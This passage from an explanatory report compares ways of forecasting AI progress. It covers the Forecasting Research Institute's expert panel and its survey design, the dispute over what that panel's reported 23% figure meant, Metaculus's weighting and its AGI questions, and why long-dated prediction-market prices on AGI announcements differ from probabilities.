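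The hardest part of the SPF to copy in an AI survey would be its owners' patience. Croushore and Stark write that in its early days the SPF hadn't gathered enough data for its results to be noteworthy. Only later could economists use it to test theories about how people form expectations, and they have now written enough articles doing so that the Philadelphia Fed maintains the *SPF Academic Bibliography*. Most of the benefit of running a survey's second or third round comes long after the work and goes largely to other people, which a central bank can accept more easily than a researcher on a two-year grant.

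### Repeated surveys in late 2026

Repeated surveys are more common than they were. Besides the Expert Survey, there is now the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which had reached its eighth wave by spring 2026. AI Digest runs a yearly survey about the near future of AI. Anthropic's question about a Nobel-level discovery has been put to the American public twice.

Lack of time and changes in method affect small teams that update their own forecasts as much as they affect surveys of thousands of people. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they intend to update their forecasts regularly, but their second-quarter update came out in mid-August because they had been busy with other publications and changes to their model. They now prefer to estimate when AI will take over coding from how much it speeds up software engineers. This method may be better, but the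 change makes it harder to compare their new forecasts with earlier ones.

Only two of these efforts repeatedly survey a broad group of experts about when something close to transformative AI will arrive, and each has a single owner. AI Impacts depends heavily on Grace, much as the economists' survey depended on Zarnowitz before 1990. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel started with a large grant from one philanthropic funder. Sarma and colleagues want the National Science Foundation, two American government research agencies and private donors to pay for better forecasting infrastructure that is independent of the companies whose future it predicts. With more funders, a series would be less likely to end because one of them changed its priorities.

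Long series are even rarer. The Expert Survey's first wave was followed by a gap of six years, then three more waves within 30 months. The panel has more rounds but only began in 2025. Sarma and colleagues also argue that if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, even annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions. No survey of AI authors has yet been published annually for more than two years in a row.

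## What does a standing panel of experts add?

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to collect forecasts about AI roughly every month for at least three years. It sent out the first survey in June 2025 and had finished nine by 10 June 2026, about one every six weeks. Because the same people answer each time and some questions resolve within months or a few years, the institute can score the forecasters. The large surveys of AI authors have not done this.

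### Whom the institute recruited

The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute drew up lists for four fields. The computer scientists were highly cited researchers of various ages and people who had written top-rated papers for leading conferences. The economists had written much-cited work on AI and technology, belonged to an existing panel of American economists or attended conferences on the economics of AI. The industry experts had contributed to the most advanced models or worked at heavily funded AI companies, and the policy experts came from organisations that lead the debate. The institute also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and invitees could recommend others.

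By the end of the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey. The last column of the table groups them by current job and includes people who joined through recommendations, so its total is higher than the number recruited from the lists.

| Field | People on the lists | Took part | Share | Experts on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% | 68 |
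| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% | 119 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7% | 339 |

Ten of the panel's computer scientists are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI, and 54 of its 68 economists are professors. But only 20 panelists work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel includes few of the people who see the most advanced systems before release.

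Murphy and colleagues found two large differences between the people they set out to reach and those who took part. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of the target group but 8% of the respondents. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, made up 14% of the target group but 28% of the respondents. This broad category included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. If the target group and the respondents had come from the same list, people with these ties would have been about 2.4 times as likely to take part as people without them, and laboratory staff about 0.4 times as likely as everyone else.

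To correct for this, the researchers weighted the answers so that the respondents resembled the target group in age, gender, education, experience, continent, field and these two affiliations. In the first wave, weighting cut the share with ties to Effective Altruism to 12% and raised the share from top laboratories to 16%. The forecasts hardly changed, with a median effect of zero and a largest effect of about 0.4 of the standard deviation of the answers. The panel's headline results therefore don't depend on having too many effective altruists. The researchers can't tell from weighting whether the laboratory staff who agreed to take part think like the many who didn't. AI Impacts' demographic checks on the Expert Survey have the same weakness.

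Two other groups answer the same questions: 60 superforecasters, out of 67 invited, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies, so they are probably more attentive than the average citizen, even though the institute weights their answers to match the population.

### Pay, questions and written reasons

LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys, or about $167 for each one they complete. Superforecasters get half as much, and members of the public get $8 a survey. The median expert in the first three waves spent 44 minutes on each survey, so the pay was about $227 an hour. That isn't much more than the Expert Survey on Progress in AI pays, which is $50 for about 15 minutes, or $200 an hour.

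The institute adds prizes for accuracy, which it measures with proper scoring rules once the outcomes are known. It also gives prizes for the best written explanations of forecasts. People and language models judge the explanations together, and the institute keeps the criteria secret so that nobody can write to please the judges.

A typical wave has five or six questions. For an event, panelists give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give three values, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Forecast dates range from a few months ahead to 2100. Each question comes with resolution criteria and, where possible, past figures.

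These aids can also mislead. When the institute asked how much of Americans' working time generative AI would assist in 2030, it told panelists that the share was 2%. The study behind that figure later gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert answered 18%, and nobody knows what the answer would have been if panelists had been told 4.1%.

Resolution criteria help only if people read them closely. In Wave 2, panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of 2027. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and coauthor of the paper, told the Forecasting Research Institute that he had looked up the prize's rules and found that at least two years must pass after a solution is published. That made success by the deadline almost impossible, so he gave it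 2%. The median expert gave it 10%, so many experts had probably either missed the rule or ignored it.

By the end of the third wave, experts and superforecasters had written over 600,000 words explaining their forecasts. The explanations show that panelists can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. One expert wrote that progress since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five years. Another called progress over roughly the same period immense and thought it could lead to highly autonomous systems. More data about the recent past probably wouldn't settle a disagreement like this, because the experts disagree about how to extrapolate from it.

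### What the first three waves found

The experts expected AI to have large effects. Their median forecasts for 2030 had AI using 7% of American electricity and driverless cars providing 20% of ride-hailing trips, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The median probability for the Millennium Prize question was 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On average, experts gave a 32% chance that by 2040 AI would reach at least level 9 on the Technological Richter Scale, the level of agriculture or the industrial revolution.

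Murphy and colleagues compared 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. The public predicted significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. Superforecasters were much closer to the experts. Their answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, and they predicted less progress in 26%. The gap was sometimes wide, as with driverless cars, where the median superforecaster said 8% and the experts said 20%. Drug discovery was the only subject on which superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts.

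The four kinds of experts gave similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of fields, 32 showed a significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Murphy and colleagues call this close to chance, and the excess is weak evidence of real differences because the comparisons overlap. The groups are also small, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences. The result still counts against the common belief that economists are sceptics and company staff are enthusiasts, at least among the company staff who joined.

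Experts within each field disagreed widely. A quarter of all the experts put the chance of AI help with a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Individual experts were also unsure of their own forecasts. To compare these two sources of spread, Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three values and pooled the curves. The pool shows what would happen if someone picked an expert at random and then drew an outcome from that expert's forecast. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, splits exactly into two parts:

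total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' mean forecasts.

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours, another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance of the individual forecasts is 100. Their means each lie 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is therefore 200, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

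The real panel's results are close to this example. Across all questions of this kind, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%. A policymaker who learned which expert had the best forecast would therefore still face about half of the variance. In the example, the standard deviation would fall only from 14 points to 10.

Disagreement between experts accounts for a larger share of the spread in forecasts for later dates. In the forecasts of working hours, the pooled standard deviation rose from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030, while the share due to each expert's own uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. These shares are approximate because panelists give only the middle half of their range, and the rest is estimated from a fitted curve.

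### Long-range forecasts in 2026

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave dates, assuming this would happen.

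The table shows the main results. The last two rows give the average level on the Technological Richter Scale that people expected AI to reach by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked this question in Wave 1 and later repeated it, and the averages include only people who answered both times.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% | – |
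| 50% date, if they do | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| 50% date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expected level of impact, Wave 1 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Expected level of impact, Wave 8 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

Experts also gave a 25% chance of agreement on AGI by 2039, again assuming it comes before 2100. Without that condition, someone who held exactly the median views would give a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25).

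In the first waves, superforecasters usually expected less progress than experts did. In Wave 8, they gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks. They had also raised their expected level of impact by twice as much as the experts had, though they still expected slightly less impact overall.

The changes in the last two rows are small. The experts' increase of 0.20 is a fifth of the distance from electricity (level 8) to agriculture (level 9). But the same people answered the same question nine months apart, so a new sample or new wording can't explain the changes. The share of these experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

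The repeated question was about AI's impact, and the panel's members now expect AI to matter more. The institute has not yet reported a second round of AGI dates, so readers can't tell whether the members expect AGI sooner than they did in 2025.

Wave 9, held in May and June, covered harm from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They gave estimates for two of the three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 that the institute had written for Wave 1. In the slow-progress scenario, the median expert gave a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median estimates were 5% and 10%.

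To combine these into a single estimate, a reader would need to know how likely experts think each scenario is. In November 2025, the institute appeared to publish that figure for the rapid scenario, but critics soon found that it meant something else.

### Is 23% of the panel the same as a 23% chance?

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant and some household robots can load a dishwasher. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A moderate scenario lies between them. The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The paper and the launch announcement both reported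 the 23% as the chance of rapid progress that the average expert saw.

The share of a panel expected to choose an answer is different from the probability that most of the panel will choose it. One panelist might be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. Another might see a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect a share of 23%, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance.

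The second panelist's best answer also depends on the scoring. If the penalty is the squared error, as it is at the institute, the best answer is 23%, the probability-weighted average of the possible shares, even though this panelist is sure the true share won't be near 23%. If the penalty is the absolute error, the best answer is 0%, the more likely of the two outcomes.

More generally, let P be the probability that progress is rapid, r the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it is, and n the share that would choose "rapid" anyway if it isn't. The expected share is

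P × r + (1 − P) × n.

A single answer isn't enough to work out all three numbers. If panelists expected r to be 90% and n to be 10%, an answer of 23% would imply a probability of about 16%. If they expected 60% and 5% instead, the same answer would imply about 33%.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, gives an example in the other direction. An expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. On an imaginary panel of 57, this expert expects 49 people to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it is slow. The expert's best answer is therefore 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 people. That is 37% of the panel (titotal's rounded figure is 35%), well above the expert's own 23%.

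Probably few panelists did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly about the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, has said he misread it, and titotal points out that the institute's own paper had confused the versions too. If every panelist had given their own probability of rapid progress, the original claim would have been correct by accident. More likely, some did and others forecast the vote, so nobody can say exactly what the 23% measures.

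The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording. The paper now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Copies of both texts on other websites still have the old wording.

Ezra Karger, a co-author of the paper, argued that the error had no large effect on the results because several pieces of evidence support each main finding. The finding most at risk is that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Separately from the disputed question, that finding also rests on a forecast that white-collar employment will grow by 2% by 2030, whereas Elon Musk had endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by then. But titotal replies that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that the disputed one came closest to what people most want to know.

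Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also argues in a comment on titotal's post that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. Metaculus forecasters, for example, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. People who expect less progress than the slow scenario can still choose it as the best match, but the label "slow" may have led some of them to treat that much progress as a minimum.

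### Why let a future panel decide?

The institute asks for forecasts of the panel's vote mainly because nobody can measure whether progress was "rapid", and in 2030 reasonable people may disagree about which scenario came true. The vote will be a definite number, so the institute can score the forecasts and pay prizes for accuracy.

Karger adds that asking panelists to predict other people's opinions separates their own views from the group's. A panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still accurately forecast what everyone else will say. A commenter on the post says researchers often ask people about others' opinions because people may be reluctant to reveal their own. titotal objects that two people can give the same answer for different reasons, one because they expect the panel to judge correctly and the other because they think it will vote at random.

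To solve this, titotal suggests asking for both. Panelists would first give their own probabilities for the three scenarios, which nobody could score. They would then estimate either the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, or the share of the panel that will agree with them if progress turns out to be rapid. The institute could score those estimates in 2030. The extra questions would have made the survey longer but avoided the dispute.

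The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on the panel's judgment, but it has a better form. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. That is a yes-or-no event, so their answers are probabilities, though they can still differ from the chance that AGI will exist. For example, a forecaster might see a 90% chance of AGI by 2100, an 85% chance that a majority will recognise it if it exists, and a 5% chance that a majority will mistakenly say it exists if it doesn't. The forecaster's answer should then be 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 77%.

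The larger difficulty is that the panel may no longer exist when the question ends in 2100. The institute has planned for at least three years of surveys. Unless someone maintains the panel and replaces its members, there will be no vote to settle the forecasts. This risk is much smaller for a question about 2030.

A summary can distort the answers to even a careful question. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that the institute's blog post on Wave 5 made superforecasters seem "bullish" about AI's ability to match them, and says that the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment maintains the list from which the institute recruited its superforecasters, and has a commercial interest in how they compare with AI.

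### The panel and the author surveys

LEAP and the Expert Survey on Progress in AI differ in almost every part of their design.

| | LEAP | Expert Survey on Progress in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys so far | Nine in the first year | Four in eight years |
| Wait for results | Eight weeks for Wave 2 | Under three months for 2023, 21 months for 2024 |
| Experts | 339 across the first three waves | 1,580 analysed in 2024 |
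| Selection | Prominent people in four fields | Everyone reachable who published at six venues |
| Participation | About 7% of the people listed | 10% in 2024 |
| Respondents | The same each time | Mostly new each time |
| Prizes for accuracy | Yes | No |

The larger sample measures opinion at a single point in time more precisely. If half of the respondents agree with a statement, the margin of error from chance is about 5 percentage points with 339 people, about 2.5 with 1,580, and 12 with LEAP's 68 economists.

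A panel measures change more precisely than fresh samples of the same size, because lasting differences between individuals cancel out when the same people answer twice. If ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers, a panel of size n measures the average change as precisely as two fresh samples of n/(1 − ρ) people each. With a correlation of 0.8, a panel of 300 would be as good as two fresh samples of 1,500 each. LEAP's correlation may be lower, but it is probably substantial, since 74% of those who answered the repeated question stayed within one level of their first answer.

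A standing panel works only if its members keep responding. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% after the first wave, then by 4%. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives 277 experts for that wave, and at most 339 can have completed the first, so the initial fall would be no more than about 18%. By either count, most of the loss came early. Nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8, at least 66% of those who started. When Zhang and colleagues went back to the Expert Survey's 2016 respondents three years later, they could match only 49 of 352. Regular contact and pay probably help keep people on the panel, but the shorter interval must have helped too.

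Staying on the panel may also change how members forecast, a problem that a fresh sample of authors doesn't have. The institute shows members how their forecasts compare with everyone else's and, as questions resolve, how accurate they were. This feedback should make them better forecasters, but it will also make them less like their colleagues outside the panel, who don't get it. If members' forecasts converge over the years, some of them may have just moved towards the average they saw.

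The two projects also survey different people. The Expert Survey covers publishing AI researchers, including those whose views are not usually sought. LEAP also includes economists and policy researchers, but the institute had to decide who counts as prominent, and people may be prominent partly because they have expressed strong views about AI in public.

LEAP's frequency also helps less than it seems to in tracking a single opinion, because most questions are new in each wave and the institute repeated none until Wave 8. The panel offers many forecasts on many subjects but, so far, only one measured change over time, whereas the Expert Survey has asked for its HLMI date four times. The institute plans to repeat more questions from the second year on, and answering an AGI question in the same words every spring would take panelists only a few minutes.

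Scoring would be the hardest feature to add to author surveys, because they seldom include the same person twice. LEAP will build up a forecasting record for each panelist, and Murphy and colleagues hope to use it to find out whose views about the distant future deserve more weight. This relies on the untested assumption that people who are good at forecasting next year's electricity use or benchmark results are also good at forecasting AGI. The institute included both near and distant questions partly to compare the two. For now it can learn whether accurate short-term forecasters expect a different future from everyone else, but not whether they are right about it.

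## What can forecasting platforms and prediction markets tell us instead?

The Forecasting Research Institute has so far reported only one set of AGI dates from its panel. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets leave a question open for years and update the figure whenever someone changes a forecast or makes a trade, so they can show how opinion changes from month to month. But their organisers don't choose who takes part, and a market price can be far from the probability traders have in mind.

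### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform that anyone can join. On a question about a date, each user spreads 100% probability over the calendar and can revise the forecast at any time. According to the site's FAQ, Metaculus keeps the latest forecast from each person, numbers them from oldest to newest and gives the nth one a weight proportional to

e^√n.

It then averages the distributions using these weights and publishes the 50% date, with a range that covers the middle half of the probability.

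These weights strongly favour recent forecasts. About 1,800 people have answered the site's best-known AI question, but under this formula the newest 60 or so carry half of the weight. Forecasts made in 2020 and never updated therefore can't keep the date from moving. But a few dozen people reacting to the same news can move it by months, so the result is less like a poll of 1,800 people than it looks.

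Forecasters mostly earn points rather than money. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule like the Brier score, and compares each forecaster with chance and with everyone else on the question. It averages the score over the time the question was open, so forecasters who are right early score higher. But they get no points until a question resolves, and the one about weakly general AI can stay open until 2200. Users who forecast it carefully probably do so out of interest or habits they learned on shorter questions.

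Metaculus also records less about people's reasons than the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does. Users can comment and propose "key factors". In October 2025 these included a Chinese war against Taiwan, labelled as making weakly general AI arrive earlier, and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

### What counts as general AI on Metaculus

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier of Metaculus's two main AI questions. Its author is the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the site and uses the username Anthony. Its original title was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and Metaculus later added "weakly". The harder question, about the "first general AI system", followed the same year. Each question requires a single system to pass four tests.

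| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-only Turing test of the type required for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | An average of 90%, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large multiple-choice exam |
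| Mathematics or programming | A score in the top quarter on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt |
| Play or handiwork | All 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, after less than 100 hours of play | Assembly of a detailed model car from written instructions |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that a typical college graduate should find the tasks in the first column easy. The second column requires only that some humans can do each task, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the criteria. The model car is a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, which the blog Forecasting AI Futures also mentions.

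Some of the easier question's conditions are hard to meet for reasons unrelated to a system's ability. The system must have been trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, but a language model trained on much of the web has very likely been trained on more. Another condition refers to the Loebner Prize, which no longer runs. AI companies also have little reason to enter one system for all four tests. A model could therefore do a great deal of useful work without anyone showing that it meets the conditions.

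The rules partly allow for this. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of its author and two AI experts he selects. The resolution date is then the day the system's abilities first became public, which may be well before the vote.

The opposite criticism is that the tests are too easy. Apart from the Turing test, they are narrow tasks, and a company could train a system to pass them that was good at little else. Both questions require a "unified" system that can, for example, explain its answers. This rules out a bundle of separate programs, but not a single system trained narrowly for the tests. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the harder question will resolve on a system that the market's creator wouldn't call AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the number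 means little, but the concern is reasonable.

Both Metaculus questions require less of AI than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, so Metaculus forecasters should give earlier dates than surveyed experts give for HLMI, even if the two groups hold the same views about AI.

### How the dates have moved

The table gives the 50% dates, with the range covering the middle half of the probability in brackets. The first three readings come from The Decoder and the rest from Metaculus's own pages.

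| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | – |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | – |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
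| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. Eleven of those months can be explained without any bad news about AI. If forecasters see the same chance of arrival in every month, their 50% date moves a month later for each month in which nothing happens. The expected wait grew only from about 20 months to 25. Over roughly the same period, the forecast date for the first general AI system moved slightly earlier, so forecasters had apparently not become more pessimistic about AI in general. Some may have realised how long the easier question's odd conditions could delay its resolution.

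Both dates then moved earlier in the three months to 26 October 2026, by almost a year for weakly general AI and about two years for general AI. By the end, a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI was on dates before 23 September, over a month earlier. This may be reasonable, because the question can resolve to an earlier date if an existing system turns out to qualify. Some of that probability may also come from people who haven't updated their forecasts.

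Sarma and colleagues write that Metaculus timelines have shortened from 50 years to five, counting from 2025, even where the criteria involve robotics. But in October 2025, the forecast date for the harder question was still more than seven and a half years away. Their five-year figure described opinion better a year later.

Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median answer was 28 months in October 2026, down from 33 a year earlier. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the site's date for the first *general* AI system, although superintelligence should be harder to achieve. The sum isn't strictly valid, because both forecasts have long tails of late dates, so the 50% date for the two periods together would fall later than the sum of the medians. Only 357 people had answered the superintelligence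 question, compared with 1,900 for general AI. Metaculus answers can't be combined as if one well-informed person had given them all.

### What prediction markets pay for

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that usually pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance can buy at 60 cents and expect to gain 10 cents. Buying pushes the price up, and people who think the price is too high push it back down by betting against the event. So in a busy market that settles soon, the price is often a good summary of what traders believe.

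Manifold uses play money called mana (Ṁ). Anyone can create a market there, and the creator normally decides how it resolves. Kalshi, an American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, use real money. The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts* reports that people traded contracts with a face value of nearly $18 billion on Kalshi in May 2026.

The AGI contracts on Kalshi pay out on an announcement of AGI. One resolves to Yes "if OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", and OpenAI itself is the source for verifying the outcome. The cryptocurrency wallet Solflare relays Kalshi's markets, and its page *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed prices in April 2026 of 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

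A second contract, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, covers every company, public or private. Its condition is that a company "officially announces that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". The announcement must explicitly use the word achieved, attained, reached or developed. Describing a system as "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" or a step "toward AGI" isn't enough. In June 2026 the price was 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

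A start-up that wanted attention could trigger this contract without having built anything remarkable. A company with a remarkable system may also have good reasons not to announce it. Under an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, an independent panel was to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and a declaration would have changed the companies' rights. These prices therefore reflect expectations about marketing, law and corporate strategy as well as technology. Metaculus has also asked about announcements. In October 2025 its users gave a 1% chance that a major AI laboratory would claim by the end of the year to have developed AGI.

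Manifold has markets that resolve based on a tested capability. One uses Metaculus's criteria for the first general AI system and showed an expected year of 2036. Another, *AGI When?*, resolves to the year when an AI system can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, and showed an expected year of 2046. The first market requires an adversarial Turing test and three other achievements, so it should have the later date, but its date is ten years earlier. The two figures may come from different times, or the markets' creators may have different standards for the test. Traders also may not have bothered to bring the prices into line, since only 23 people had traded in the first market, compared with 1,100 in the second.

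An expected year is an average, so it can be much later than the 50% date. Someone who gives transformative AI a 75% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 25% chance of arriving in 2090 has a 50% date of 2030 but an expected year of 2045.

Around the end of 2025, The Information compared three prediction markets. Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036. Only the Manifold figure is about when AGI will arrive, although the article presented all the figures as clues to when AI will be as smart as a person.

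### Why a distant price is not a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 in nine years if an event happens, and everyone agrees that its chance is 60%. The expected payment is 60 cents. A buyer has to hand over the money now, though, and could have earned 4% a year on it elsewhere. If the stake earns nothing, the contract is worth

0.60 / 1.04⁹ ≈ $0.42.

Someone who took the price for a probability would underestimate the chance by 18 percentage points.

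Someone also has to take the other side. The matching No contract has a 40% chance of paying $1, so it is worth about 28 cents to these traders. The two contracts together are worth 70 cents to them, but an exchange has to collect a dollar for each new pair because one of the two will pay out a dollar. If everyone agrees on 60%, no split of that dollar will attract both a Yes buyer and a No buyer.

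People will trade only if they disagree enough. If an optimist gives the event probability p and a pessimist gives it q, the most they will pay between them is

(p + 1 − q) / 1.04⁹,

which reaches $1 only when p − q is at least 0.42. For example, an optimist at 80% and a pessimist at 30% could agree on a Yes price between 51 and 56 cents. Everyone with a moderate opinion would do better to leave their money in the bank, so the price comes from the people furthest apart.

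Prices for very unlikely events are also unreliable. A trader who is certain that an event won't happen can earn 4% a year only by buying No at 70 cents or less, so they have no reason to correct a Yes price below 30 cents. A low price on a distant AGI contract may therefore overstate the chance, although the simple calculation suggested that distant prices are too low.

The delay is shorter for Yes buyers if the exchange pays as soon as the event happens. If AGI arrives after two years, they collect then, whereas anyone who bought No can be paid only at the deadline. That makes Yes relatively more attractive and pushes its price up.

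### Thin trading, literal wording and worthless winnings

Few people may want to trade on AGI. Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's in January 2026, according to *Mantic Monday* on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Traders do bet on AI questions that resolve quickly. The Information reports that wagers on the latest OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in a week.

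Thin trading seems to have distorted the prices of Kalshi's contract on an announcement by any company. The prices imply about a 34% chance of an announcement in each year up to 2029. If none has come by then, the chance would be 19% in 2029 and 7% in 2030. This drop is more likely to come from too few people trading the later deadlines to correct their prices than from traders believing that companies will lose interest in the term.

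Literal wording can also decide who wins. Kalshi ran a contract on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" during an earnings call in January 2026. The executive said "Warner Brothers", so Kalshi settled it as No. The AGI contract lists specific verbs, so on a literal reading a company that declared it had "built" AGI might not qualify, and a trader who was right about the technology could still lose. Alexander's impression in January was that exchanges had handled disputed outcomes as well as they could. By November, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, he complained about people who game resolution criteria on Metaculus and in the markets.

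Some outcomes would also make winnings worthless. A person who bets on AGI can't spend the money if AI kills everyone, and may have little use for it if AI makes almost everything cheap. If the payout would be worthless in a fifth of the cases where the event happens, the contract with a 60% chance would have a useful payout only 48% of the time, and its value today would fall from 42 cents to 34.

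Points don't remove this bias. In October 2026, Metaculus users put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. The 168 people who answered may believe that, but predicting survival is also the only way to do well, because no one will be alive to take away their points if humans go extinct.

### Interest, shorter deadlines and conditions

An exchange can compensate traders for waiting by paying interest on their stakes. Kalshi began doing this in 2024, at a variable rate that was initially about 4%, and Polymarket has paid a similar rate on some long-dated markets. If the interest matches what traders could earn elsewhere, the price of the nine-year contract returns to about 60 cents. But traders who expect AGI soon may expect much higher returns from shares in AI companies. If they expect those shares to return 10% a year and the exchange pays 4%, the contract is still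 worth only about 36 cents to them. Interest also doesn't solve the problems of thin trading and worthless winnings.

When questions resolve sooner, traders give up less interest and everyone learns earlier who was right. At 4% interest, a contract that pays $1 in six months if an event with a 60% chance happens is worth about 59 cents. In October 2026, 755 Metaculus users gave a median forecast of 96.5% for the best score achieved before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. But people who agree about next year's test results can still disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive, so it is hard to draw conclusions about its arrival from such a score.

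A conditional question can connect the two by asking how likely a later event is if an earlier one happens. Sarma and colleagues recommend such questions because officials can't tell from an ordinary forecast how their decisions would change the outcome. Prediction markets have offered few of them. Alexander says this is because the exchange must refund everyone if the condition isn't met, and because such contracts attract fewer customers than sports contracts do.

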